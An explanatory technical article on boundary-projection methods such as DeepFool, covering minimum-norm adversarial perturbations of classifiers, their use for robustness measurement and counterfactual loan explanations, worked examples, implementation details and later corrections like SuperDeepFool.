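# Boundary projection: finding the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision, for attacks and for explanations

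## Background: decision boundaries and the smallest change that flips a decision

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or loan applications into approvals and refusals. Boundary-projection methods start from one input and look for the smallest change that moves it into a different class. They treat the curved border between two classes as if it were flat, move the input to the nearest point on that flat border, and repeat from there. The best-known of these methods, DeepFool (2015), was designed to measure how easily small disturbances mislead a classifier. The same calculation can also be used to work out what a refused loan applicant would have needed to change to get the loan.

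### Scores, margin and boundary

Most classifiers compute one number per class, a score (papers on neural networks say "logit"), and the class with the highest score is the decision. Take a bank whose classifier looks at two features, income x₁ and debt x₂, both in units of $10,000, and computes

score for approval = 2x₁ − 2x₂

score for refusal = 2 − x₁ + 2x₂

An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $50,000 is the point x = (4, 5). Approval scores −2 and refusal scores 8, so the bank refuses. Only the difference between the two scores matters here, and that difference is the margin function f, the score of one class minus the score of another:

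f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 2

For this applicant f = −10. A negative f means refusal and a positive f means approval. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, so f is zero there. In this example the boundary is a straight line in the plane of income and debt. A crossing is a point on the boundary or just beyond it, where the decision changes. With more than two classes, each pair has its own margin function, and a tie between two classes is part of the decision boundary only if no third class scores higher.

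The gradient of f, written ∇f, lists how fast f rises with each feature. Here it is (3, −4), so another $10,000 of income adds 3 to the margin and another $10,000 of debt subtracts 4. These slopes are the same for every applicant because f is linear. In a neural network, they vary from one input to the next. Linearization replaces f near a point with the linear function that has the same value and gradient there. This approximation is good close to the point but may be poor farther away.

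For a common family of networks, those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the linear approximation is exact in the neighbourhood of a point, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. But the number of pieces can be very large. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. With two loan features and one hidden layer of 100 units, that bound is around ten thousand. With the 784 pixels of a small image as inputs instead, the exponent rises from 2 to 784.

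### What counts as small

Which change r is smallest depends on how we measure its size, and a norm is one way to measure it. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all features. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single feature, so a change to every pixel of an image can still be small if no pixel changes much.

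Each norm has a dual norm, which measures gradients instead of changes. The dual norm of a gradient g is the largest value of g·r (multiply feature by feature, then add) over all changes r of length 1. In plain terms it is the most that a change of length 1 can raise a flat f. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual; in general ℓp pairs with ℓq where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since a unit of change closes at most that much of the gap, the distance from x to a flat boundary is the gap divided by the dual norm:

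distance = |f(x)| / ‖∇f‖ in the dual norm

For the refused applicant the gap is 10, and the three norms recommend rather different things.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Distance | Shortest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2.5 | Debt down $25,000, income unchanged |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | Income up $12,000, debt down $16,000 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | about 1.43 | Income up and debt down by about $14,300 each |

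ℓ1 puts the whole change into the one feature with the steepest slope. ℓ2 spreads it in proportion to the slopes, and ℓ∞ moves every feature that helps by the same amount. None of these is the right answer in itself. Even the units matter: with income in thousands of dollars and debt still in tens of thousands, the ℓ2 distance would be about 2.49 instead of 2, and nearly the whole of the shortest change would fall on debt. The tables of a bank do not settle whether a $10,000 rise in income is as large a change as a $10,000 cut in debt.

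### The minimum-norm problem

The central problem is then easy to write down. Given an input x,

minimise ‖r‖ subject to class(x + r) ≠ class(x)

A solution r is a minimum-norm perturbation. Usually x + r must also be a legal input; for example, a pixel cannot be brighter than white. A smallest change need not exist, because every point strictly past the boundary has another such point slightly closer to x. Croce and Hein avoid this problem by counting a tie as a success, which puts the solution on the boundary. In practice, a method lengthens r very slightly at the end to make sure the decision flips.

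A stricter version names the class that x + r must reach. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) minimised the ℓ2 norm of r while requiring the network to assign a chosen label to x + r and keeping all pixels in range. The changes they found were so small that people could hardly see them. Such changes to photographs of various things made AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, classify every one as an ostrich. They called these inputs "adversarial examples", a term still used for inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them.

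Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until the digits were barely readable, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Their computed perturbations had less than a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and brought accuracy on the altered digits to zero. So the decision boundary can be very close to an input even when it is far away in most directions, and random probing would probably miss the nearest crossing.

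### Who wants the answer

A robustness tester wants to know the length of r. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) collect this distance for every input in a test set. For each size ε, they plot the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no change of size ε or less can flip. They argue for comparing models by the whole curve because two models' curves can cross, so the model that looks more robust may depend on the ε chosen.

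An attacker wants to use the change r, for example to get an input past a malware detector. The attacker does not much care whether r is the shortest possible change, as long as nobody notices it.

The third party is a person who asks why a decision went against them. A counterfactual explanation answers with a nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as "with $25,000 less debt, the bank would have approved you." *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) restates the 2017 definition by Wachter and colleagues, which again minimises the change needed for the classifier to return the desired class. The size of the change should reflect the effort of making it in real life, which depends on the application, though many software packages simply use a norm. People typically ask for such explanations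 when an outcome is unexpected or unwelcome. Artelt and colleagues add a legal motive, citing a reading of the EU AI Act under which people subject to an algorithmic decision have a right to an explanation of it. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are fundamentally the same.

### Why exact answers are rare

For the bank's flat boundary, one division gives the distance. A neural network's boundary curves, and the region of approved applicants may have dents or consist of several separate parts. Finding the nearest boundary point is then a non-convex problem, so a point can be closer to the applicant than the boundary points around it without being the closest overall. If an applicant lies between two of these parts, finding the nearest point of one doesn't show whether the other is closer.

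Finding the nearest boundary crossing in a ReLU network is partly a combinatorial problem. For any input, each unit is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs zero). If the state of every unit is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and the nearest crossing is easy to find. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks of 300 units for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which allow up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Its solver tries out a unit's possible states only when it has to. It proved several properties of these networks, but a single input could still take a few hours.

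Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For such problems, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two flaws in the original proof. It did not show that a solution could be short enough to write down and check quickly, and it encoded true and false incorrectly as real numbers. They repaired both flaws and showed that the problem remains as hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

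Their theorem concerns reachability, the question of whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. That question is more general than how far away the nearest crossing is, so its hardness does not automatically carry over to finding the distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that even approximating the distance is hard in the ℓ1 norm. Unless every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time (P = NP), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true distance in a network of n neurons. For ten thousand neurons, that factor is about 9.

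Finding the smallest change can still be hard when we count changed features instead of measuring lengths. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies the smallest number of yes/no features that must be flipped to change a decision. A polynomial-time algorithm finds this number for a perceptron, whose boundary is flat, but the problem is NP-complete for networks with several layers.

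These results concern worst cases, so they leave open whether only contrived networks are this hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes a result by Soltanalian that counts against the simplest version of that idea. Even when a little random noise is added to every weight of a network, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average, barring another collapse that complexity theorists think unlikely. Approximate methods could still do well on the networks people actually train, and the evidence there is more encouraging.

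### Upper bounds, and how far off they are

Practical methods don't prove that they have found the nearest point where the decision flips. They follow gradients to one such point and report the distance to it. The nearest one can't be farther away, so the reported distance is an upper bound on the true one. An overestimate makes the model look more robust than it is, and Croce and Hein found that attacks sometimes overestimate the distance drastically. In an explanation of a loan decision, the same error means telling the borrower to pay off more debt than necessary.

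The error can be measured only where an exact solver finishes. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran Reluplex on a digit classifier with 24 units in each hidden layer, starting from the output of a strong gradient attack. In the ℓ∞ norm, the solver finished on 38 of 90 tasks, and on those the attack was on average within about 12% of the provable minimum. In many instances, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter, because gradient descent had stopped at a crossing that was the nearest only locally.

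Newer heuristics come closer to the optimum, at least on tables of personal and financial data. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) compares its heuristic with certified optima in 3,448 cases and comes within 1% of the optimum in 82.7% of them. An exact solver could certify only these cases, out of 9,000, in the time allowed, and they may well be the easier ones. Large image classifiers usually have no certified optimum to compare with. Scionis and colleagues instead use the shortest distance that any attack in a large pool finds for each input, which is still only an upper bound on the smallest change.

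The distance to the decision boundary can also be bounded from below. Weng and colleagues enclose each ReLU whose state is uncertain between two straight lines and compute a radius within which no change can flip the decision. On small networks, the true distance was two to three times this certified radius, but the method handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds. The true distance lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful change found by an attack.

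### Gradients or labels only

Croce and Hein distinguish white-box attacks, with full control over the network, from black-box attacks, which may only query it. Whoever holds the model can compute scores and gradients at any input, but an outsider may see only the label, which for two classes amounts to the sign of f. An outsider can still find a boundary crossing by taking any approved application, halving the segment between it and the refused one, keeping the half whose ends have different labels, and repeating. Finding the direction in which the boundary is closest takes many more queries. In the loan example, the bank can run boundary projection but the applicant can't, because the method needs both the value of f and its gradient at every step.

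## The projection step and the DeepFool algorithm

### The shortest move onto a flat boundary

Boundary projection repeats one small calculation, the shortest move from a point onto a flat boundary. Take a linear margin function f(x) = w·x + c, where w lists the slopes and c is a constant. The points where f is zero form a straight line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. A move r lands on the hyperplane if it closes the gap exactly:

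w·r = −f(x)

Infinitely many moves do this. To find the shortest, split r into a part that runs along w and a part at a right angle to w. The right-angled part adds nothing to w·r, so it does nothing to close the gap, yet by Pythagoras it makes r longer. The shortest move therefore has no such part. It is a multiple of w, say r = t·w, and putting that into the equation gives t|w|² = −f(x), where |w| is the ℓ2 length of w. Hence

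r = −f(x) w / |w|²

The length of this move is |f(x)| / |w|. The minus sign sets its direction, so the move goes along w, increasing f, when f(x) is negative, and against w when f(x) is positive.

The move r is also perpendicular to the boundary. If p and q are two points on the hyperplane, then w·p + c = 0 and w·q + c = 0, and subtracting gives w·(p − q) = 0. So w is perpendicular to every direction within the hyperplane, and so is r, because it is parallel to w.

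At the point (0, 0), the function f = 3a + 4b − 10 equals −10. Here w = (3, 4) and |w|² = 25, so r = (10/25)(3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), a move of length 2. This lands on the line f = 0, since 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Changing only b would take 2.5 units, and changing only a would take about 3.33. The point (2, 1), which is also on the line and one unit from (1.2, 1.6), is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 from the origin. The same formula gives the earlier ℓ2 answer for the refused loan applicant.

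### DeepFool for two classes

A neural network's boundary curves, so a single projection rarely lands on it. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed repeating the projection until the decision changes. They wanted to measure how small a change could flip a decision. Szegedy and colleagues had already searched for small perturbations by numerical optimisation, but their method was too slow for large datasets. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of a gradient, was quick but coarse. The DeepFool paper appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2016.

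For two classes, with f as the margin function and x as the input, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start at x₀ = x.
2. Compute f and its gradient ∇f at the current point xᵢ, and linearize f there.
3. Take the projection step rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / |∇f(xᵢ)|², and move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.
4. If f still has the sign it had at x, go back to 2.
5. Otherwise add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

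The steps add up to the straight line from x to the final point. The size of the perturbation is the length of that line. This length is less than that of the path if the path bends.

In a ReLU network, f is piecewise linear. If the first projection lands in the same piece as x, it lands exactly on the boundary. Otherwise, the slopes are different where it lands, and the method has to project again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues typically needed fewer than three iterations, and Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) report in *SuperDeepFool* that the method usually takes fewer than four on current image classifiers.

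### Newton's method and the extra 2%

Steps 2 and 3 are an old technique based on Newton's method, which finds a zero of a function of one variable by following the tangent to where it reaches zero. This gives the rule x − f(x)/f′(x). With many variables and a single equation, the linearized function is zero on a whole hyperplane, so we have to choose one point on it. Choosing the point closest to x gives the projection step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that, for two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for an equation with more unknowns than constraints, which numerical analysts call the normal flow method. They add that it also amounts to gradient descent with a step size that adapts at every iteration.

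To see how the iterates behave, suppose f = a² + b² − 1, which is zero on the circle of radius 1, and the starting point is (2, 0), outside the circle. The gradient is (2a, 2b), so at (2, 0) we have f = 3 and ∇f = (4, 0). The step is −3/16 × (4, 0) = (−0.75, 0), which gives the new point (1.25, 0). Since b stays at zero throughout, only a changes.

| Step | a | f | Distance left to the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
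| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.025 | 0.0506 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 1.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |

Each step replaces a by (a + 1/a)/2, which changes the remaining distance from d = a − 1 to d²/(2a). Because the distance gets squared, the iterates approach 1 very fast. The new distance is always positive, so a stays above 1. Geometrically, this is because f curves upwards, so its tangent lies below it and reaches zero before a gets to 1.

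In exact arithmetic the loop would never end here, because the sign of f never changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that the iterates can often converge to a point on the boundary, so they multiply the total perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, to cross it. After three steps on the circle the total is −0.9997. Multiplying it by 1.02 gives −1.0197, which puts the final point at 0.980, inside the circle.

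Whether the iterates stay short of the boundary depends on which way f curves. From (0.5, 0), inside the same circle, the first step lands at 1.25, well past the boundary, and DeepFool stops there.

For the speed of convergence there is a theorem. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, assume that within some ball around the starting point the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance and its length never falls below μ. They set

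δ = L |f(x₀)| / (2μ²)

and show that if δ is below 1 and the ball is large enough, the steps converge to a zero of f, with

|f(xₖ)| ≤ (2μ²/L) · δ^(2ᵏ)

after k steps. The exponent 2ᵏ doubles each time, which is the squaring seen in the table. On the circle L = 2. From (1.25, 0), a ball of radius 0.5 gives μ = 1.5 and δ = 0.25, and the theorem then promises that f is at most 0.0088 after two more steps; the true value is 0.0006. From (2, 0) no ball satisfies the conditions, although the method converges from there anyway. The conditions are sufficient and somewhat strict.

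They do rule out gradients close to zero, which are a real danger. DeepFool always takes the full step, the gap divided by the length of the gradient, and this can be enormous where f is nearly flat. At (0.01, 0), almost at the centre of the circle, f is −0.9999 and the gradient has length 0.02. The first step is 50 units long, when 0.99 would have been enough, and DeepFool accepts it because the sign of f has changed. Polyak and Tremba guard against this by shortening a step when the gradient is small compared with the gap. One version of their method needs only L. From the same point, it doubles the distance from the centre six times, to 0.64, before it takes a full step to about 1.10.

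ReLU networks don't quite meet the theorem's assumptions, because their gradients jump between linear pieces and no constant L exists for a region that contains such a jump. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a similar convergence result for DeepFool, which also requires a smooth f. For networks used in practice, the evidence that a few steps suffice is empirical.

### Many classes

With more than two classes, every rival class k has a margin function against the current class:

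fₖ(x) = score of k − score of the current class

All of these are negative as long as the current class wins. If the scores are linear, the region where it wins is a polyhedron, each face of which borders on one rival, and the shortest way out leads through the nearest face. DeepFool computes the distance to every rival's boundary,

distance to k = |fₖ(x)| / |∇fₖ(x)|

and takes the projection step towards the smallest one. For linear scores this solves the problem exactly. It may seem that a third class could have the highest score at the landing point, in which case the tie there would not be part of the decision boundary at all. But then the straight line from x would have crossed the third class's hyperplane earlier on, and that hyperplane would have been the nearest.

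DeepFool moves toward the class with the nearest boundary, which is not always the class with the second-highest score. Suppose a photograph scores 12 for cat, 10 for lynx and 6 for dog, and the gradient of the margin has length 1 for lynx and 4 for dog. Dividing each margin by its gradient length puts the lynx boundary 2 units away and the dog boundary 1.5 units away, so DeepFool moves toward dog.

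A network's scores are not linear, so DeepFool recomputes every gap, gradient and distance after each step, and the next step may move toward a different class, such as lynx. It stops as soon as the label differs from the original, whatever the new label is. For this reason, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, list DeepFool as an attack that cannot target a chosen class.

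That restriction comes from the stopping rule and the choice of the nearest rival. The projection formula works for any pair of classes. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, mention earlier work that used a simplified, targeted, single-step DeepFool to estimate distances for training images. A version that runs to completion would also have to check that the chosen class has the highest score, since a third class can outscore it along the way.

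### Other norms

To measure the change in an ℓp norm other than ℓ2, DeepFool needs two alterations: the distance to each rival uses the dual norm ℓq of the gradient, and the step itself takes a different shape. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the shortest step that closes the gap. With w as the gradient of the margin for the nearest rival, each feature j changes by

rⱼ = |f| / ‖w‖_q^q × |wⱼ|^(q−1) × sign(wⱼ)

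where ‖w‖_q^q is the sum of the |wⱼ|^q. For p = 2 the exponent q − 1 is 1, and the formula reduces to the perpendicular step. For p = ∞ the exponent is zero, so every feature with a nonzero slope changes by the same amount, |f| / ‖w‖₁, in whichever direction helps.

For f = 3a + 4b − 10 at the origin, the ℓ2 move was (1.2, 1.6). With p = 3, so q = 1.5, it is about (1.31, 1.52), and in the ℓ∞ norm it is about (1.43, 1.43). As p grows, the changes to a and b become more equal. Only the ℓ2 move is perpendicular to the line f = 0. The other two meet the line at a slant because, measured in their own norms, they are shorter than the perpendicular move.

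The formula breaks down at p = 1, where the exponent q is infinite. Polyak and Tremba, who derive the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps for equations in general, also give a step for this case, which changes only the feature with the steepest slope. In the example, this step is (0, 2.5). Since each step changes one feature, a run of only a few steps leaves most features unchanged.

The norm can also change which rival is nearest, because the distances depend on it. In the cat photograph, dog was the nearest rival in the ℓ2 norm. If the steep slope towards dog came from a single pixel while the gentler slope towards lynx was spread evenly over thousands, lynx would probably be nearer in the ℓ∞ norm, where changing every pixel is no larger a step than changing one pixel by the same amount.

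### From the algorithm to working code

The DeepFool algorithm leaves several decisions to the implementer. For example, CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, compares the current class only with the other classes that have the highest scores. By default it considers ten classes, including the current one. Without this limit, a thousand-class network would need a thousand gradients at every step. However, the limit can exclude the nearest class if that class has a low score and a very steep margin.

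The library also stops after 50 iterations, and it clips every intermediate image to the legal range of pixel values. The original problem has no such range, so clipping can undo part of a projection. The code adds 0.00001 to each gap, which according to a comment prevents a gap of zero. This constant also helps on the circle, where it moves the fourth step to about 0.999995, just across the boundary, and the loop ends. The code multiplies the total by 1.02 only after the loop, then clips again and returns the result. It does not classify the returned image, and it returns one even if all 50 iterations failed, so the caller has to check the label.

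CleverHans works with the raw scores, while Mickisch and colleagues describe DeepFool in terms of class probabilities, which a network computes from the scores with a function called softmax. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the decision boundary is the same either way, but the linearization differs. Far from the boundary, one probability is almost 1 and the rest are almost 0, so their difference hardly changes and its gradient nearly vanishes. The refused loan applicant was 2 units from the bank's boundary. On the raw scores, a single step covers exactly that distance, but on the probabilities the first step would be about 2,200 units long, or $22 million.

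Such details make "the DeepFool distance" ambiguous. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors in attack code. Papernot and colleagues had wanted to prevent such differences with a common reference library, because a high score on a robustness benchmark may be due to a weak implementation of the attack rather than a robust model. They ask researchers to report the library's version number and every parameter with their results.

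### The experiments of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six image classifiers. A small convolutional network (LeNet) and a fully connected network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Another LeNet and a Network in Network (NIN) model sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. CaffeNet and GoogLeNet were pretrained on ImageNet, which has large photographs and a thousand classes.

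For each image they divided the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image, then averaged the ratios over the test set. A value of 0.02 means the perturbation is 2% as long as the image. They compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and with the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues, which solves a series of problems that penalise long perturbations. The table gives the average relative size, with the time for one image in brackets.

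| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Penalised optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | none |
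| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | none |

The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop, so times can only be compared within a row. DeepFool was at least 30 times faster than penalised optimisation, and its perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller. It was 4 to 10 times slower than the fast gradient sign method, but its perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times smaller on the small images and 13 to 25 times smaller on ImageNet.

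The table makes DeepFool's advantage over the fast gradient sign method look somewhat larger than it is. The sign method takes a step of fixed size ε, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ε for each network to the smallest value that fooled it on 90% of the images. An image close to the boundary therefore received the same large step as one far from it, whereas DeepFool fits the step length to each image. The sign step is also the natural step for the ℓ∞ norm, but the table measures it in ℓ2. In a second comparison, they ran DeepFool with its ℓ∞ step and measured both methods in that norm. DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller on the four small networks, but now by a factor of about 2 to 3.

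Cinà and colleagues observe that each new attack in this literature beats its predecessors, but in experiments that differ in models, implementations and the number of times an attack may query the network. The 2015 comparison allowed DeepFool and the fast gradient method very different amounts of computation. But a two- to threefold difference in perturbation size, measured in the norm that the fast gradient method is designed for, is hard to explain by the set-up alone.

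Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that they were the first to measure the robustness of leading classifiers on a dataset as large as ImageNet. They also wrote that a perturbation a thousand times smaller than the image is enough to fool these networks. The average perturbations they measured were larger, about one part in 370 for CaffeNet and one in 530 for GoogLeNet, but people can still hardly see them.

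### Fine-tuning and misleading measurements

The same group then trained each of the four small networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) on perturbed images only, once with DeepFool's images and once with those of the fast gradient sign method. As a control, they trained each network for five more epochs on the original images.

Training on DeepFool's images increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% for the digit classifiers and about 40% for NIN. Much of the gain came within a single epoch. The test error also fell a little, for example from 1% to 0.8% for the LeNet on digits and from 22.6% to 20.0% for the LeNet on CIFAR-10. Training on images from the fast gradient sign method raised the test error of all four networks and in some cases made them less robust. The error rose from 1% to 4.4% and from 1.7% to 4.9% on the two digit classifiers, and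 from 11.5% to 21.2% on NIN.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these perturbations were too large. If a change is large enough that a person would read a handwritten 1 as a 7, training the network to keep calling it a 1 teaches it the wrong label. They tested this by multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training. As they expected, the larger the factor, the less robust the resulting network. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed only the length of the perturbations and not the direction.

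The gain in robustness is harder to judge, because DeepFool both produced the training images and measured the result. Training could cause DeepFool to find a more distant point on the decision boundary without moving the nearest one farther away. The lower test error was measured without DeepFool, but on unperturbed images, so it does not measure robustness.

In their last experiment, they fine-tuned NIN on images from the fast gradient sign method, this time with a much lower learning rate, and measured its robustness after each epoch with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the benefit of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first extra epoch that DeepFool detected. They concluded that an imprecise attack can mislead researchers about robustness, and they presented DeepFool as the accurate way to measure it.

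The warning still applies, although DeepFool's claim to accuracy no longer holds. Scionis and colleagues see this problem in current tests, where a high score may reflect a strong defence or just a weak attack. The same doubt applies to DeepFool's distances.

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track the distance from images to the decision boundary during training. For a convolutional network trained on small pictures of clothing, they averaged this distance over 1,000 random images after each of 40 epochs. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while the test error was still improving. Training on adversarial examples made the decline considerably smaller. They interpret the decline as a sign that ordinary training draws the boundary towards the data. This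 is plausible, and the pattern held on three datasets and in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. But DeepFool gives upper bounds on the distance, and these could also fall if the network became easier for DeepFool to attack as training went on.

### No guarantee of the shortest change

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote in their original paper that DeepFool is greedy and "not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation". Each step is the shortest one from the current point to the current flat approximation of the boundary. The algorithm doesn't account for how far the point has already moved from x, and it doesn't move the final point along the boundary to bring it closer to x. The researchers had observed that the perturbations were very small in practice and considered them good approximations of the minimum.

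The theory of Newton's method has the same gap. Polyak and Tremba prove that their steps reach a solution but say they cannot guarantee it is the one closest to the starting point, and they leave an algorithm for finding the closest one to future research. For image classifiers, DeepFool's perturbations turned out to be substantially larger than necessary. On a CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reduced the median ℓ2 perturbation from DeepFool's 0.15 to 0.10 by adding a step that corrects the perturbation's direction.

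## Why the first crossing is not the nearest, and how later methods correct it

### Conditions on the nearest crossing

Suppose r is the shortest move from an input x₀ to a point with a different decision. Then x₀ + r lies on the decision boundary, because any point strictly past the boundary could be moved closer to x₀ and still have a different decision from x₀.

The move must also be perpendicular to the boundary where it arrives. If it arrived at a slant, we could shorten it by sliding its end point a little along the boundary. The gradient of f is also perpendicular to the boundary, so r must be parallel to ∇f(x₀ + r), the gradient at the end point. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how close they are to parallel. It is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles.

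Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use these two conditions to diagnose DeepFool. The second assumes that the boundary is smooth where r meets it and that no limit on pixel values restricts r. The boundary of a ReLU network has corners, and the nearest crossing can be at the tip of one, where no single direction is perpendicular to the boundary.

A point can meet both conditions without being the nearest crossing. For example, f = a² + 4b² − 4 is zero on an ellipse 4 units wide and 2 units high. If we start inside it at x₀ = (1, 0.5), exactly two points on the ellipse meet both conditions. One is the nearest crossing, (1.111, 0.832), at a distance of 0.350, and the other is the farthest point on the ellipse, (−1.990, −0.100), at a distance of 3.05.

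Curvature distinguishes the nearest point from the farthest. The radius of curvature at a point is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. Where a boundary wraps around x₀, a point on it can be the nearest only if this radius is at least as large as the point's distance to x₀. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) also note this limit in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. On the ellipse, the radius is 2.70 at the nearest point, well above its distance of 0.350, and 0.52 at the farthest point, well below its distance of 3.05. Even a point that also passes this test may be the nearest only among its neighbours, with a closer crossing elsewhere.

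### DeepFool on the ellipse

At x₀ = (1, 0.5), f is −2 and its gradient is (2, 4). The projection step is 2/20 × (2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4), which has length 0.447. It leads to (1.2, 0.9), where f is 0.68. The sign has changed, so DeepFool stops after one step. This example leaves out the 2% by which DeepFool then lengthens the move.

That point is past the boundary. Shortening the move until f is zero cuts its length to 0.353. The direction is also slightly wrong, since the move and the gradient at the new endpoint are 7 degrees apart.

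To correct the direction, go back to DeepFool's point x = (1.2, 0.9) and compute the gradient there, g = (2.4, 7.2). Draw the line through x at a right angle to g. It runs roughly parallel to the nearby stretch of the ellipse. The shortest move from x₀ to this line leads to

x₀ + ((x − x₀)·g / |g|²) g

This repeats the projection step from the original point instead of the current one. The vector x − x₀ is (0.2, 0.4), its dot product with g is 3.36, and |g|² is 57.6, so the new move is (0.14, 0.42). It still ends past the boundary, and shortening it gives a length of 0.350, which agrees with the true minimum to more than three decimals.

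| Move from (1, 0.5) | End point | Length | Angle to the gradient at the end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool step | (1.200, 0.900) | 0.447 | 8.1° |
| DeepFool step, shortened | (1.158, 0.815) | 0.353 | 7.0° |
| Re-projected | (1.140, 0.920) | 0.443 | 1.2° |
| Re-projected, shortened | (1.111, 0.832) | 0.350 | under 0.1° |
| Nearest crossing | (1.111, 0.832) | 0.350 | 0° |

DeepFool's move was 28% too long, and nearly all of the excess came from overshooting the boundary. The error in direction added less than 1%.

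### DeepFool on image classifiers

On real networks, the wrong direction lengthens the perturbation much more. To test the first condition, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. If a perturbation ends on the boundary, any reduction should restore the original label. Most of DeepFool's perturbations still flipped the label until they were shortened by about a tenth.

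A line search removes this excess cheaply, because it only has to find where f changes sign along one straight line. On a Wide ResNet, a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, it cut DeepFool's typical perturbation from 0.19 to 0.16. The corrected method described below reached 0.09 with a line search and 0.10 without one. So of the 0.10 by which DeepFool was too long, the line search removed only 0.03. (Another experiment in the same paper gives DeepFool 0.26 on the same kind of network, so the exact values deserve some caution.)

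Most of the remaining excess distance comes from the direction of the steps. DeepFool doesn't use x₀ after the first step, so if the gradient changes direction along the way, the path drifts sideways and no later step corrects it.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at its end point. On a LeNet it averaged 0.89, which is fairly close to parallel. On the ResNet-18 it averaged only 0.14, the cosine of 82 degrees, so the perturbation ran almost along the local boundary instead of across it. A little of the misalignment may arise because DeepFool's end point is somewhat past the boundary. In a separate measurement, they scaled each perturbation back to the boundary, and the cosines were not concentrated near 1 there either.

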